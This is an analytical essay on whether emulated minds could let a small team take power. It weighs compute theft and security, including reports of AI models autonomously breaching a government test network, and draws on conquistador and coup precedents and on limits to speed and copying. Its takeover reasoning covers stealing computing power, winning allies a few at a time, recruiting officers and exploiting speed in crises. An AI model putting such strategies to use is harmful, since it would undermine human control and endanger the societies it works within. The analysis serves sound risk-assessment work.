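An overhang gives a small team power only if it can get hold of the computers. If owners can protect their machines, the team has to buy or rent them, and it can run only as many copies as it can pay for. The owners can also raise their prices or refuse to sell. Eckersley and Sandberg think emulation would be comparatively safe in such a world, which is much like the one Hanson describes.

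If computing time is easy to steal, a team hardly needs money. Suppose a hundred emulated hackers take a week to break into enough computers to run another hundred copies of themselves. Their number doubles every week and passes 100,000 in the tenth. Countries with the largest data centres would no longer be the strongest, because someone else might control their machines. A government that feared this might attack the suspected thieves first. Eckersley and Sandberg expect emulation to destabilise relations between countries if computing time is easy to steal, and such an attack is one way that could happen.

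Stealing enough computing power to run an early emulation would be difficult. The memo estimates that each one would need 3 to 5 petabytes of memory, spread over 10,000 to 40,000 chips that exchange signals many times per millisecond, so thousands of hijacked laptops would be no use. The thieves would need a large part of a major data centre, and its owner would notice $40,000 worth of computing disappearing every hour. Sending a three-petabyte mind to the stolen machines over a 10-gigabit connection would take 28 days. Cheaper and more compact emulations would remove these obstacles, so slow, expensive computing makes theft harder as well as limiting the number of emulations.

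Security also determines whether researchers should publish their work. If computers are secure, openness lets many groups start emulations at about the same time, and no group can get far ahead by using a secret method. Shulman's private firm would lose its main advantage. But if they aren't secure, openness gives anyone who can hijack computers a mind to run on them. Eckersley and Sandberg leaned towards thinking computers can be secured, so they tentatively recommended open science and free software. Anyone worried about partial emulations will dislike that advice, because publishing such emulations is the quickest way to get them to AI developers.

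Good security does nothing, however, to stop a government like the one behind Shulman's national project from taking computers by law.

### How secure computers are now

Recent tests of AI systems weaken the hope that ordinary security will be enough. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with strong security controls and no deliberate way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every run they completed. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. No model had beaten even AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended network until April.

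Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the network took five months to design, build and secure. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 attempts, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra broke into it in all 11 runs that finished. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the network to remain secure for much longer.

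The test was easier than a real attack in some important ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, which are active in the public versions. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a setup error gave the model a head start and that no security team was watching the network. A large data centre has staff who can investigate strange activity and disconnect machines. In a separate evaluation using real systems, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra failed most of the 226 challenges, but it solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

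Evidence from real attacks is more mixed. In September, Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) reported a warning from Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders can. Software makers were then fixing flaws at a record rate, and nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks. By late November the NCSC had seen one, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026), but the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, so ordinary precautions could presumably have protected many of the victims.

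The cost of an attack no longer offers much protection. At $168 each, more than 200 attempts like those in the AISI test would cost less than running one emulation for an hour. If emulation arrived tomorrow, it would be unwise to assume that owners could keep control of their computers.

Emulation is not imminent, though, and the same AI systems can help defenders. Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) quotes the NCSC's head, Richard Horne, as saying that developers had fixed more than a thousand flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, in a single month. Decades of such work might make computers much harder to attack, unless new software adds flaws as quickly as people remove old ones. Until that becomes clearer, the case for publishing brain-scanning methods, which require expensive laboratories,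 is stronger than the case for publishing a mind that anyone with enough stolen chips could run.

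## What the record of clever people and small groups shows

For decades the armies of Sweden, Finland and Norway gave intelligence tests to most of their countries' young men. Researchers have since matched the scores to the men's later pay and jobs, which is better evidence about the effects of cleverness than stories about Feynman or Mensa. The evidence on small groups is rougher, but a few have taken over large countries.

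### Test scores and pay

*The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) used the records of 59,000 Swedish men who took the army's cognitive test at 18 or 19, and followed their careers for eleven years around the age of 40. Better-paid men generally had higher scores, but only up to about €60,000 a year. Above that, average scores levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean, equivalent to an IQ of about 115, which is higher than that of around 84 per cent of people. The top 1 per cent of earners scored slightly lower than the men just beneath them. The University of Amsterdam (2023) reported that luck probably played a major role, along with the social environment a man was born into.

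This result doesn't hold in the neighbouring countries, which weakens it as evidence that cleverness stops mattering near the top. Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, did the same analysis for 336,000 Finnish men. The two countries look very similar except among the top tenth of earners, where Finnish scores keep rising with earnings, and rise faster towards the very top. Bernt Bratsberg, Ole Rogeberg and Terviö found the same in Norway in a later paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024).

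Nobody knows why Sweden is different. Terviö suggests that the two countries may separate wages from business profits differently, or that Sweden's future high earners didn't try very hard on the test. The Swedish result also depends on few people, since the top 1 per cent was only about 590 men (Wash Park Prophet, a blog, 2023). The Finnish and Norwegian samples are each about six times as large, so they probably deserve more weight.

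But the disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because in all three countries most of the best-paid men were clever but not exceptionally so. In Finland and Norway, the top 1 per cent of earners scored about one standard deviation above men on middling pay. The average score in Finland's top 1 per cent was around the 80th percentile.

### Chief executives and politicians

Pay is only a rough measure of power. Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, in *Are CEOs born leaders?*, used army data on 1.3 million Swedish men to study the 26,000 who became chief executives. Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017), in *Who Becomes a Politician?*, did a similar study of about 50,000 elected Swedish politicians, though they had test scores only for the men.

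| Group in Sweden | Men with lower test scores | Number of places |
|---|---|---|
| Mayors | 75 per cent | 290 |
| Members of parliament | 80 per cent | 349 |
| Chief executives of large companies | 83 per cent | about 150 men in seven years |

The first two percentages are average scores converted into ranks on a bell curve, and the third is for the median chief executive. All three groups are clearly above average, but none is close to genius, and doctors outscore the politicians.

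The army's psychologists also interviewed each conscript and graded qualities such as persistence, emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility. This grade was a better predictor than the intelligence test of who would become a chief executive. When Adams and colleagues combined the two scores with height, the interview grade got 58 per cent of the weight, intelligence 31 per cent and height 12 per cent. They estimated that an extra centimetre of height counted for about as much as 0.9 of an IQ point.

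Even the combination of traits explains little about who gets to the top. The median chief executive of a large company had a better combination than 95 per cent of men, but earned more than 99.9 per cent of them. There were 18,000 men with a better combination than his who worked as managers but didn't run a large company, more than a hundred for every man who ran one.

Family connections don't seem to account for the politicians' success. Dal Bó and colleagues found that the gap between politicians' scores and their brothers' was 70 per cent as large as the gap between politicians and the population. The politicians' fathers were also spread fairly evenly across the Swedish income range.

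These findings count against the idea that someone could take power by copying a gifted manager. Sweden already has far more suitable people than top jobs, so another hundred thousand would mostly add to the competition for those jobs. Research, however, has no fixed number of places. Terviö cites a Finnish study in which about 7 per cent of men with the top score on a test of visual reasoning became inventors, compared with less than 1 per cent of men below the median. A project that copied its best engineers could therefore expect many more inventions, but it would still have to find a way to turn them into authority.

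### Why geniuses are scarce at the top

Suppose test scores and worldly success both follow a bell curve, with a correlation of 0.4 between them. The most successful 1 per cent will then have an average test score 1.07 standard deviations above the mean, which is close to the figure in the Nordic studies.

About 32 people in every million score at least four standard deviations above the mean, an IQ of 160 or more. In this model about a quarter of them reach the top 1 per cent, so their chances are 24 times as good as an average person's. But the top 1 per cent of a million people is 10,000 people, and only about eight of them are geniuses. Because geniuses are so rare among powerful people, an observer might wrongly conclude that genius doesn't help people gain power.

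Long-term studies of gifted children fit this picture. In 1921 the psychologist Lewis Terman began following about 1,500 high-scoring Californian children, most of whom had good careers. His testers turned down William Shockley and Luis Alvarez, who both later won Nobel Prizes in physics, and none of the children they accepted won one. Nobel Prizes are so rare that this proves very little. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which began testing American teenagers in the 1970s, is more informative. Even within the top 1 per cent, the highest scorers later earned more doctorates and patents than the lowest. This counts against Chollet's view that extra intelligence stops helping above an IQ of about 130, at least in science and invention.

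We can learn little from these studies about minds cleverer than any human. The Swedish army reports scores from 1 to 9, and everyone in the top 4 per cent gets a 9, so a good engineering student and von Neumann would get the same score. Above the top of the scale, the benefits of intelligence might keep growing at the same rate, level off or suddenly increase, and all three would fit the data equally well.

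The studies are more relevant to the first emulations, which would be as clever as the people scanned. But they compare people who think at roughly the same speed and each exist only once, so we can't learn from them what a thousandfold speed-up or a million copies would do. They are a fair guide to a single copy running at human speed, which would probably have a good career and no unusual power if it had the same rights and opportunities as the original person.

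### Why countries might gain more than people

Patel expected many able minds to matter more than one great one because of Garett Jones's comparison of individuals with nations. In *Hive Mind* (2015), Jones argues that one extra IQ point goes with about 1 per cent more pay for a person but about 6 per cent more income per head for a country. Compounded over ten points, the gains are about 10 per cent for the person and 79 per cent for the country.

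Jones's explanation is that clever people are useful to their neighbours. They tend to save more, which pays for other people's machines and buildings, and they cooperate more readily when they expect to deal with someone again. They also make fewer mistakes, which matters a lot when one person's mistake can ruin a team's work. A worker's own pay reflects only a small part of these benefits.

The national figures are much less reliable than the Nordic ones. Many of them come from collections by the psychologist Richard Lynn, who critics say relied on small or unrepresentative samples for many poor countries. Lynn put the average IQ in sub-Saharan Africa below 70, but Jelte Wicherts and colleagues reviewed the studies from the region and estimated it at about 82. The two estimates differ by more than the ten-point gap in the example above.

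Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because rich countries have better schools, food and medicine, all of which could raise scores. Average scores can rise faster than innate ability is likely to. In Terviö's data, Finns born in the mid-1970s scored about 0.4 standard deviations higher than those born in 1962, equivalent to six IQ points.

The sixfold difference may be badly wrong, but Jones's explanation for it is plausible. If it's right, a project would get more from a hundred thousand good engineers than from one genius. But the project might not keep the gains. On Jones's account, most of the benefit goes to people other than the clever worker, so a firm full of able copies would also enrich its customers, suppliers and neighbours. Shulman's secretive project would give away less, but it would have fewer people to trade with.

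### What a few hundred soldiers conquered

Kokotajlo (2020) argues in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* that a small group can take over without first becoming stronger than everyone else combined, though many people assume otherwise. His evidence is three conquests of the early 1500s. He was writing about AI, but the argument also applies to a small team of emulations.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people. He fought some cities, made allies of others, entered the capital, Tenochtitlan, as a visitor, and took the emperor hostage. The inhabitants drove him out the next year and killed many of his men. In May 1521 he attacked again with about 1,000 Spaniards and an estimated 80,000 to 200,000 local warriors, and the city fell.

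Francisco Pizarro reached the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. He invited the emperor to a meeting, killed his retinue and captured him, and then ruled through puppet rulers. Putting down every rebellion took another forty years. Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander with about a thousand men at a time, had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean by 1513, sometimes from enemies with more cannons than he had.

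Kokotajlo doesn't think better weapons are enough to explain the conquistadors' success. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he says that the Spaniards' guns took two minutes to reload, and that many of them swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and nearly as good. He doubts that 500 local warriors with the same equipment and training could have conquered Mexico. He thinks the invaders also benefited from experience, since the Portuguese had been taking African ports for a century and Pizarro could copy Cortés.

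On Kokotajlo's account, a conqueror persuades people to obey, a few at a time. Each victory brings new allies for the next battle, so the conqueror never has to fight everyone at once. This fits the final siege, where there was only one Spaniard for every 80 to 200 local allies. A commenter on the talk cites the historian Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* to show that these peoples were hostile to one another and looked for allies against whichever local power was strongest. The people of Tlaxcala, who supplied many of the warriors, could reasonably have thought they were using Cortés to destroy the Aztecs, and they kept special privileges under Spanish rule. Elsewhere the Spaniards left most local rulers in place and collected the tribute people were already paying.

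Disease helped too. Smallpox swept through Mexico between Cortés's retreat and his return, killing many Aztec commanders, and the Inca empire was suffering from a plague and a civil war when Pizarro arrived. After critics raised this, Kokotajlo added a caveat that such conquests might need a period of chaos, then withdrew it after reading three long histories. Dropping it seems too confident for Mexico and Peru, where it's hard to know what would have happened without the epidemics. Afonso is the better example, since he had no plague or civil war to help him. But he had excellent ships and a king who sent reinforcements, and he wanted ports rather than whole countries.

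Kokotajlo also considers whether he picked only the winners. He guesses that between six and a dozen other expeditions wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. Cortés and Pizarro nearly did the same. But the Americas had only two big empires to attack, and both fell.

These stories support Patel's claim that power depends on other people's cooperation. They also show that strangers can win that cooperation within two years if the existing rulers have many enemies, as most rulers do. A team of emulations could offer an opposition party or a discontented general a lot of skilled help. It would have more trouble getting the kind of practice the Spaniards had, because running a thousand times faster wouldn't give it more meetings with real politicians than its rivals had.

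A small advantage can also win a very large prize. One commenter on Kokotajlo's talk points out that the richest people are just good enough to stay on top of a business while it grows to the size of the world market, not a million times cleverer, luckier or more hard-working than everybody else. If conquest works like this, a slightly better team might take over a country or continent, and the size of its advantage would be a poor guide to how much it could win.

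Still, nobody has conquered the whole world. Another commenter estimates that the largest premodern empires usually stopped growing at around 60 million people, and that the Mongols, who reached about 110 million, split up within a generation. Kokotajlo blames distance, differences of language and the loss of solidarity once the enemy is weak and far away. Modern communications have removed most of the problem of distance and some of the problem of language. Conspiring copies of one mind might also stay united better than the Mongol princes did.

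### Coups

When a small group takes over a country today, it is usually by a coup. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts worldwide between 1950 and 2010, of which 227 succeeded. A success rate of about half is surprisingly high for something so dangerous, but plotters choose their moment, and the count leaves out plots that never reached an attempt.

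The plotters are also usually officers who already command soldiers, and coups led by generals succeed more often than mutinies from the ranks. Naunihal Singh, who studied coups in Ghana, argues that most soldiers want to end up on the winning side and avoid fighting each other. Plotters therefore rush to the radio station, because they will probably win if they can convince everyone that they already have.

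Clever planning and thousands of convincing voices on the telephone would help with a coup. But a team of emulations would start without rank or troops, and would need officers to join it. Shulman's national project would have officers from the beginning, while his private firm would have to recruit them, which would be much riskier because any officer it approached could report it. A coup also gives control of only one country, and the new government would face the same foreign rivals as the old one.

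### Organisations already pool thousands of minds

The online argument about whether companies are already superhuman began with the post *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity*, which argues that many organisations are cleverer than any person. They pursue goals, hire analysts, buy computers and spend money on making themselves more capable. The post concludes that people should worry about any organisation whose motives are dangerously unlike a human's. But organisations have pooled minds for centuries without any company or government racing ahead of all the others, which might suggest that pooling minds isn't enough to take over.

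Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had already pointed out that organisations aren't better than people at everything. Few could write a good novel, for example. The post replies that this doesn't matter if novels are irrelevant to an organisation's goals, which is a fair answer when the goal is power.

Other readers replied that organisations get less out of each person as they grow. Luis Bettencourt and Geoffrey West studied more than 23,000 listed companies and found that profit per employee falls with size. Staff communicate by talking and typing, and may wait hours for an answer. Copies might avoid some of this, since each would start with the same knowledge and habits.

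But diminishing returns can't be the whole explanation. Suppose output grows with the 0.9 power of the number of staff, so that doubling the staff raises output by 87 per cent. A company that grows from a thousand people to a million would then produce about 500 times as much, even though output per person would fall by about half. As one reader pointed out, organisations rule the world despite their inefficiency.

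Organisations have taken over, in the sense that governments and companies now make most of the decisions that affect large numbers of people. No single organisation rules the rest, mainly because the others are organisations too. Organisations facing weaker or divided opponents have sometimes won outright. The East India Company, founded by a group of London merchants in 1600, ruled much of India by the early nineteenth century, using an army of mostly Indian soldiers. Like Cortés, it gained a lot from quarrels among its opponents.

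The failure of organisations to take over the world is therefore some evidence that a team of copies would fail too, even if the copies coordinated perfectly. The team would face governments and companies that could hire people, raise money, form alliances and, before long, run copies of their own. It would also start small. On the middle estimates for 2026, the world's computers could run 10,000 emulations, while Walmart employs about two million people, 200 times as many. People generally don't worry that Walmart's staff will seize power, largely because most of them don't want to and stop work at the end of a shift. A team of copies chosen for loyalty to one cause would be much more dangerous per member, for as long as that loyalty lasted.

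## How much speed and numbers can achieve

Nobody has ever thought a thousand times faster than the people around them, so the records of clever conscripts and lucky conquistadors can't show how much such a speed-up would help. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) reproduces a page in which Nick Bostrom tries to imagine it. Bostrom calls such a mind a speed superintelligence, and his simplest example is an emulation running on fast hardware. At 10,000 times human speed, it could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

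Bostrom also imagines a friend dropping a teacup. An emulation running 10,000 times faster than people would see the cup fall towards the carpet for hours, and would have time to order a new one and take a nap. But if the shop delivered the next day, the emulation would wait 27 years of its own time for the new cup.

### What speed adds, according to Yudkowsky

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, argues that extra people can't replace the time needed for discoveries that depend on earlier ones. Nobody could invent the transistor until somebody had discovered electricity. He notes that Intel could have paid to double its research staff but didn't, and infers that the company expected its most valuable discoveries to depend on others that nobody had made yet. A fast mind can fit more of these dependent steps into a year.

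The obvious objection is that thinking faster is useless without also observing and acting faster. Yudkowsky accepts this for some fields. Particle physicists wait for accelerators and astronomers wait for telescope time, though mathematicians wait for almost nothing. For the fields in between, he notes that most laboratories close at night, which suggests that their researchers hold up the work more than their instruments do. That is a reasonable inference, but laboratories need researchers for physical work as well as thinking, and an emulation in a data centre would do only the thinking.

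Fast thinkers would also have good reason to build faster instruments, though building takes time too. As a shortcut, Yudkowsky suggested working out by pure thought how proteins fold, ordering custom proteins by post and using them to make molecular factories. He thought such factories would probably follow very soon after anyone solved the folding problem that way. AI systems have since become very good at predicting the shapes of proteins, and no molecular factories have followed. This suggests that getting from protein folding to a working factory takes longer than he expected. It is only a partial test, because those systems learned from decades of laboratory measurements, and predicting a natural protein's shape is easier than designing a machine.

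By 2013 Yudkowsky was less impressed by speed than he had been as a teenager. He expected better algorithms to matter more than faster hardware in an intelligence explosion. Emulations would be an exception at first. Nobody would know how to improve the algorithms in a copied brain, so speed would be one of the few things its owner could change.

### A thousand years of Einstein

*Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022) contains the best-known argument about a sped-up genius. Steven Pinker, a psychologist, thought that general intelligence was meaningless as an idea and that an all-powerful superintelligence would never exist. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, responded by imagining a neuron-by-neuron simulation of Einstein's brain running a thousand times faster than the original. Given the physics of 1904, it would discover special relativity in a few hours and general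 relativity a few days later. After a year, it would have done a thousand years of thinking in peak condition. Aaronson then added von Neumann, Jane Austen and others at the same speed, with thousands of copies, and expected them to become the main intellectual force on Earth.

Pinker replied that Einstein was not exceptional in many areas. His advice on world affairs was to create a world government, and a faster Einstein would have given the same advice sooner. Pinker also argued that the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity, so a thousandfold faster search hardly helps. If each extra element in a theory multiplies the candidates by ten, for example, the faster search gets only three elements further. Finally, he wrote that "speeding up scientists a thousandfold would not speed up science a thousandfold," because theories need data from accelerators, space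 probes and clinical trials, which would still take time to collect.

Aaronson had a good answer to the point about searching. The mind in the example already has Einstein's talent for finding shortcuts before it is sped up. He granted that Einstein might not have produced much more in a thousand years, but called that a radical view rather than a sensible default.

*Einstein-Years* (2022), a blog post about the exchange, gives some evidence for the radical view. Einstein spent his last decades working unsuccessfully on a unified theory. The post attributes this to his background and interests, which suited the problems he solved as a young man but not the ones that came next, rather than to his age. Another hundred years of work by Einstein would not have produced the Standard Model, the theory of the known particles, which many physicists developed over a century. The owner of an emulated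 Einstein could restart him from a state saved at his peak, which would remove his later obsessions but leave him with the same background and tastes. The post concludes that Aaronson's argument works if you simulate a whole community of scientists instead of one man.

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist commenting on Aaronson's post, imagines speeding up a mediocre scientist of 1910 who rejected both relativity and atoms. He expects thousands of mediocre papers. Davis has a point that speed yields more work of the same quality, but a project that chose whom to scan could avoid such people.

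Another commenter, Mateus Araújo, replies to Pinker's point about data with the example of special relativity. The theories Einstein built on existed by 1862, so a faster-thinking Einstein could have discovered it 43 years before the real one did. There may be discoveries today that likewise require only more thought, but nobody knows how many there are, or whether any would help a small team take power.

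Aaronson and Pinker returned to the subject a month later in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* (Aaronson, 2022). Pinker compared "superintelligence" to "superpower", which he said anyone can define without explaining how a machine flies or sees X-rays. Aaronson replied that people from a few centuries ago would think we had superpowers, since we can summon billions of other people onto a screen in our hands. How many years of work a fast team can do before its rivals react matters more to those rivals than what the team's abilities are called.

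### How waiting limits a speed-up

A simple example illustrates Pinker's point about data. Suppose a job takes a person 100 days, 90 of them spent thinking and 10 spent waiting for results, deliveries or other people. An emulation running a thousand times faster does the thinking in about two hours but still waits 10 days, so it finishes the job only about ten times faster than the person.

In general, if a share p of the job is waiting and the speed-up is k, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

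1 ÷ ((1 − p) ÷ k + p).

Computer scientists use the same formula, called Amdahl's law, to calculate how much a program gains when only part of it runs faster. The gain can't exceed 1 ÷ p, however large k becomes. In the example, raising the speed-up from a thousand to a million would increase the gain only from 9.9 to 10.

The waiting shares below are rough guesses for typical jobs.

| Activity | What the team waits for | Share spent waiting (p) | Gain from a thousandfold speed-up |
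|---|---|---|---|
| Proving a theorem | almost nothing | 0.1 per cent | 500 times |
| Writing software | test runs | 1 per cent | 91 times |
| Making money on markets | news, and other traders changing their minds | 30 per cent | 3.3 times |
| Laboratory research | cells, reactions and instruments | 60 per cent | 1.7 times |
| Building a factory | deliveries, machinery and concrete | 90 per cent | 1.1 times |
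| Persuading people | the listeners, who talk and think at ordinary speed | 95 per cent | 1.05 times |
| Winning office | the date of the election | 99 per cent | 1.01 times |

Someone could reasonably double or halve most of these shares, but the order would stay much the same. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, likewise expect abundant AI labour to speed up mathematics and computer science the most, and particle physics and drug development much less. They also expect institutions to keep to their timetables. In 2020, the US drug regulator held a key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because it has to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead.

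A recent proof in mathematics shows what fast machine work can do when there is almost nothing to wait for. In his 2022 exchange with Pinker, Aaronson used proving the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, as an example of a narrow goal that someone might one day give an AI. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof on 20 November 2026 that was found with the company's AI, Claude, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026). It ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified it as correct the next day after several independent checks. A drug that took as much thought to invent would still have needed years of trials. But the proof is weaker evidence about emulations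 than about AI, because Claude may have ideas that no human would have had at any speed. Alpöge also contributed, guiding the approach until Claude pulled far ahead near the end, according to *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026).

A takeover would depend most on the activities at the bottom of the table. If the table is roughly right, a fast team would be formidable at mathematics and hacking but only ordinary at building things and running for office.

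The formula leaves out some things that would help the team. It measures how soon a job ends, not how well the team does it. A fast candidate faces the same election day as everyone else but can spend a subjective century preparing. The formula also covers only a single job, whereas a team could keep dozens of projects going and work on one while waiting on the others. When an emulation had nothing to do, the team could switch it off until the results came in, so the waiting would use no computing time.

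Speed is also a bigger advantage in a crisis, when the slower side has to respond before it has thought things through. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the past century's events happening ten times faster. The Cuban missile crisis then lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. They compare this to living through the real century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. A government would be in a similar position against a fast team that could act as quickly as it thought, which might be possible in a cyberattack. If the team had to move ships or troops, the government would have about as long to respond as it does now.

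### Why a million copies do less than a million times the work

Copies run into other limits. Some have to wait for others to finish earlier steps, and some repeat work that others have done. Talking also takes longer as the group grows. A thousand copies form about half a million pairs that might need to talk, and a million copies form about 500 billion.

The earlier example of a growing company allowed for such losses by assuming that output rises as a power of the number of staff. If N copies produce N^λ times as much as one, and λ is 0.5, output grows as the square root of N. A million copies then do only as much as a thousand people who never get in each other's way. If λ is 0.9, the value used for the company, they do as much as 250,000 such people, and if it is 0.3, as much as 63.

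Yudkowsky's best example of what numbers can achieve is a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov played against more than 50,000 people on the internet. About 5,000 of them voted on a typical move. The crowd played far better than its best members could have played alone, but Kasparov won after four months. Yudkowsky later learned that Kasparov had been reading the crowd's online discussions, which makes the game weaker evidence than it first seemed. It still shows that thousands of mostly average players can lose to one great player. Copies of a strong player would avoid part of this problem because they would all be strong.

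Yudkowsky thinks science makes very poor use of extra scientists. He argues that the world changed no faster between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970, although it had many more researchers. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's guide to Bostrom's chapter on speed and numbers, used four lists of important advances and found that advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. The number of scientists probably rose by about as much, so the total number of advances hardly changed.

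Taken literally, this would mean that λ is zero and extra scientists achieve nothing. Other readers explained it better by saying that the easy discoveries come first. One had worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. Early experiments needed a sheet and a few wires, but within years a publishable result required stacking several sheets perfectly and then destroying the surface underneath. The same reader questioned whether a scientific workforce as small as that of the 1700s could keep up today's rate of progress. It almost certainly couldn't, so the extra scientists must be achieving something.

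Whether copies could outdo human scientists depends on why science scales badly. If each discovery has to wait for an earlier one, or if problems keep getting harder, copies will do no better than people. Yudkowsky puts more of the blame on human institutions and habits. Scientists spend decades in education, explain their ideas slowly in words, and work in bureaucracies that may discard good contributions. Copies of a trained scientist would skip the education, but they would still have to talk to each other, since nobody would know how to merge what two copies had learned. A million copies might also build up a bureaucracy of their own.

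Extra copies may not help with some problems. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes problems with so many interdependent parts that nobody can solve or check them piece by piece. He suggests that some kinds of strategic thinking might be like this. If he is right, a million copies could research every detail of a plan to take power and still produce no better a plan than one copy would alone.

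*Superintelligence 5* argues that a fast mind can do whatever a comparable group can, because it doesn't need to divide the task or hold meetings, but this is true only of thinking. Suppose the same computers could run either a million copies at human speed or a thousand copies at a thousand times human speed, and λ is 0.5, so that output grows with the square root of the number of copies. On a proof, where waiting takes up 0.1 per cent of the time, the thousand fast copies would get about 16 times as much done as the million slow ones. On laboratory work, where waiting takes up 60 per cent of the time, the million slow copies would get about 19 times as much done as the thousand fast ones, provided they had enough laboratories.

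### The same mind, the same mistakes

The chess crowd benefited from differences between its members that copies would lack. If 5,000 copies of one strong player voted on a move, most would choose the same one, so the vote would add little to a single copy's decision.

A group of identical minds can be much less likely to solve a hard problem than an equally large group of different ones. Suppose any one expert has a 5 per cent chance of solving a problem. If a hundred experts think about it in completely different ways, the chance that at least one succeeds is over 99 per cent. If a hundred copies of one expert all think in exactly the same way, they all succeed or all fail, so the chance stays at 5 per cent.

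Real copies would fall in between. They would start to differ as soon as they had separate experiences, and their owner could start them on different assumptions. A copy running a thousand times faster could study for a second degree in about a day, if it needed only books. But it would still be the same person with two degrees, and might dismiss the same ideas as boring. *Einstein-Years* recommends copying a few hundred different people, which would add variety but lose some of the unity that made copies attractive.

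Today's AI models are a rough comparison for copied minds, since a developer can run one model as often as it likes. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had six models read the scientific literature up to 2025 and propose more than 90,000 research projects, then compared the proposals with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The models did about as well as human communities at picking broad directions, but much worse at finding specific approaches. So a very large number of proposals didn't make up for what the models tended to miss. The test may slightly underrate the models, because a good idea gets no credit if nobody published it that year.

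### Whether thinkers or experiments are scarce

AI research is a good place to look for evidence, because its workforce already includes fast, copied minds, and much of the work is waiting for experiments to run on expensive chips. It isn't clear whether thinkers or experiments are scarcer there.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* gives conflicting evidence on whether extra researchers could make up for a shortage of computing. Whitfill and Wu looked at how four AI companies divided their spending between staff and computers from 2014 to 2024. As computing got cheaper relative to salaries, the companies bought much more of it per employee, which suggests that each can readily replace the other. The estimated elasticity of substitution is 2.58, and anything above 1 counts as ready replacement. But the largest models were also growing, so a full-scale experiment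 became more expensive even as each calculation got cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu counted experiments instead of calculations, the elasticity fell to about zero, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. They had only 27 yearly observations and assumed that every company always spent a third as much computing on research as on training, so the data can't settle the question.

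Tadepalli works out what happens if machines take over most research tasks but people still have to do the rest. With L people, a share α of the tasks automated and unlimited computing power, research can't exceed the output of

L ÷ (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

people. Here σ measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If it doesn't help at all (σ = 0) and machines do 90 per cent of the tasks, the limit is ten times the original output, the same as in the waiting formula. If it helps somewhat (σ = 0.5), the limit rises to a hundred times. Emulations could do all the desk work, but anything that needed human hands would hold them back in the same way.

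In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate how much AI progress currently speeds up further AI research. They measure progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. By their rough calculation, progress would keep accelerating by itself if each extra point made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Since coding agents arrived, the gain has been about 9 per cent, though it has been rising lately. Fast, copied workers have therefore already sped up their own field, but not yet by enough to sustain the acceleration.

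Better judgement can reduce the waiting, because someone who chooses experiments well needs fewer of them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this on eight AI research problems. A model or human expert chose which experiments to run, and the same AI programmer carried them out for everyone on a single chip. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 matched the best human results with less than half the computing, a 2.3-fold advantage (95 per cent interval 1.15 to 4.37). Since December 2025 the leading models' efficiency has doubled about every three months.

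If a team could cut the waiting by as much in the 100-day job described earlier, the 10 days would shrink to a little over four, and the job would go 22 times faster instead of ten. That is probably too hopeful for most science, because Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems with quick, clear scores. When they hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the models' efficiency roughly halved.

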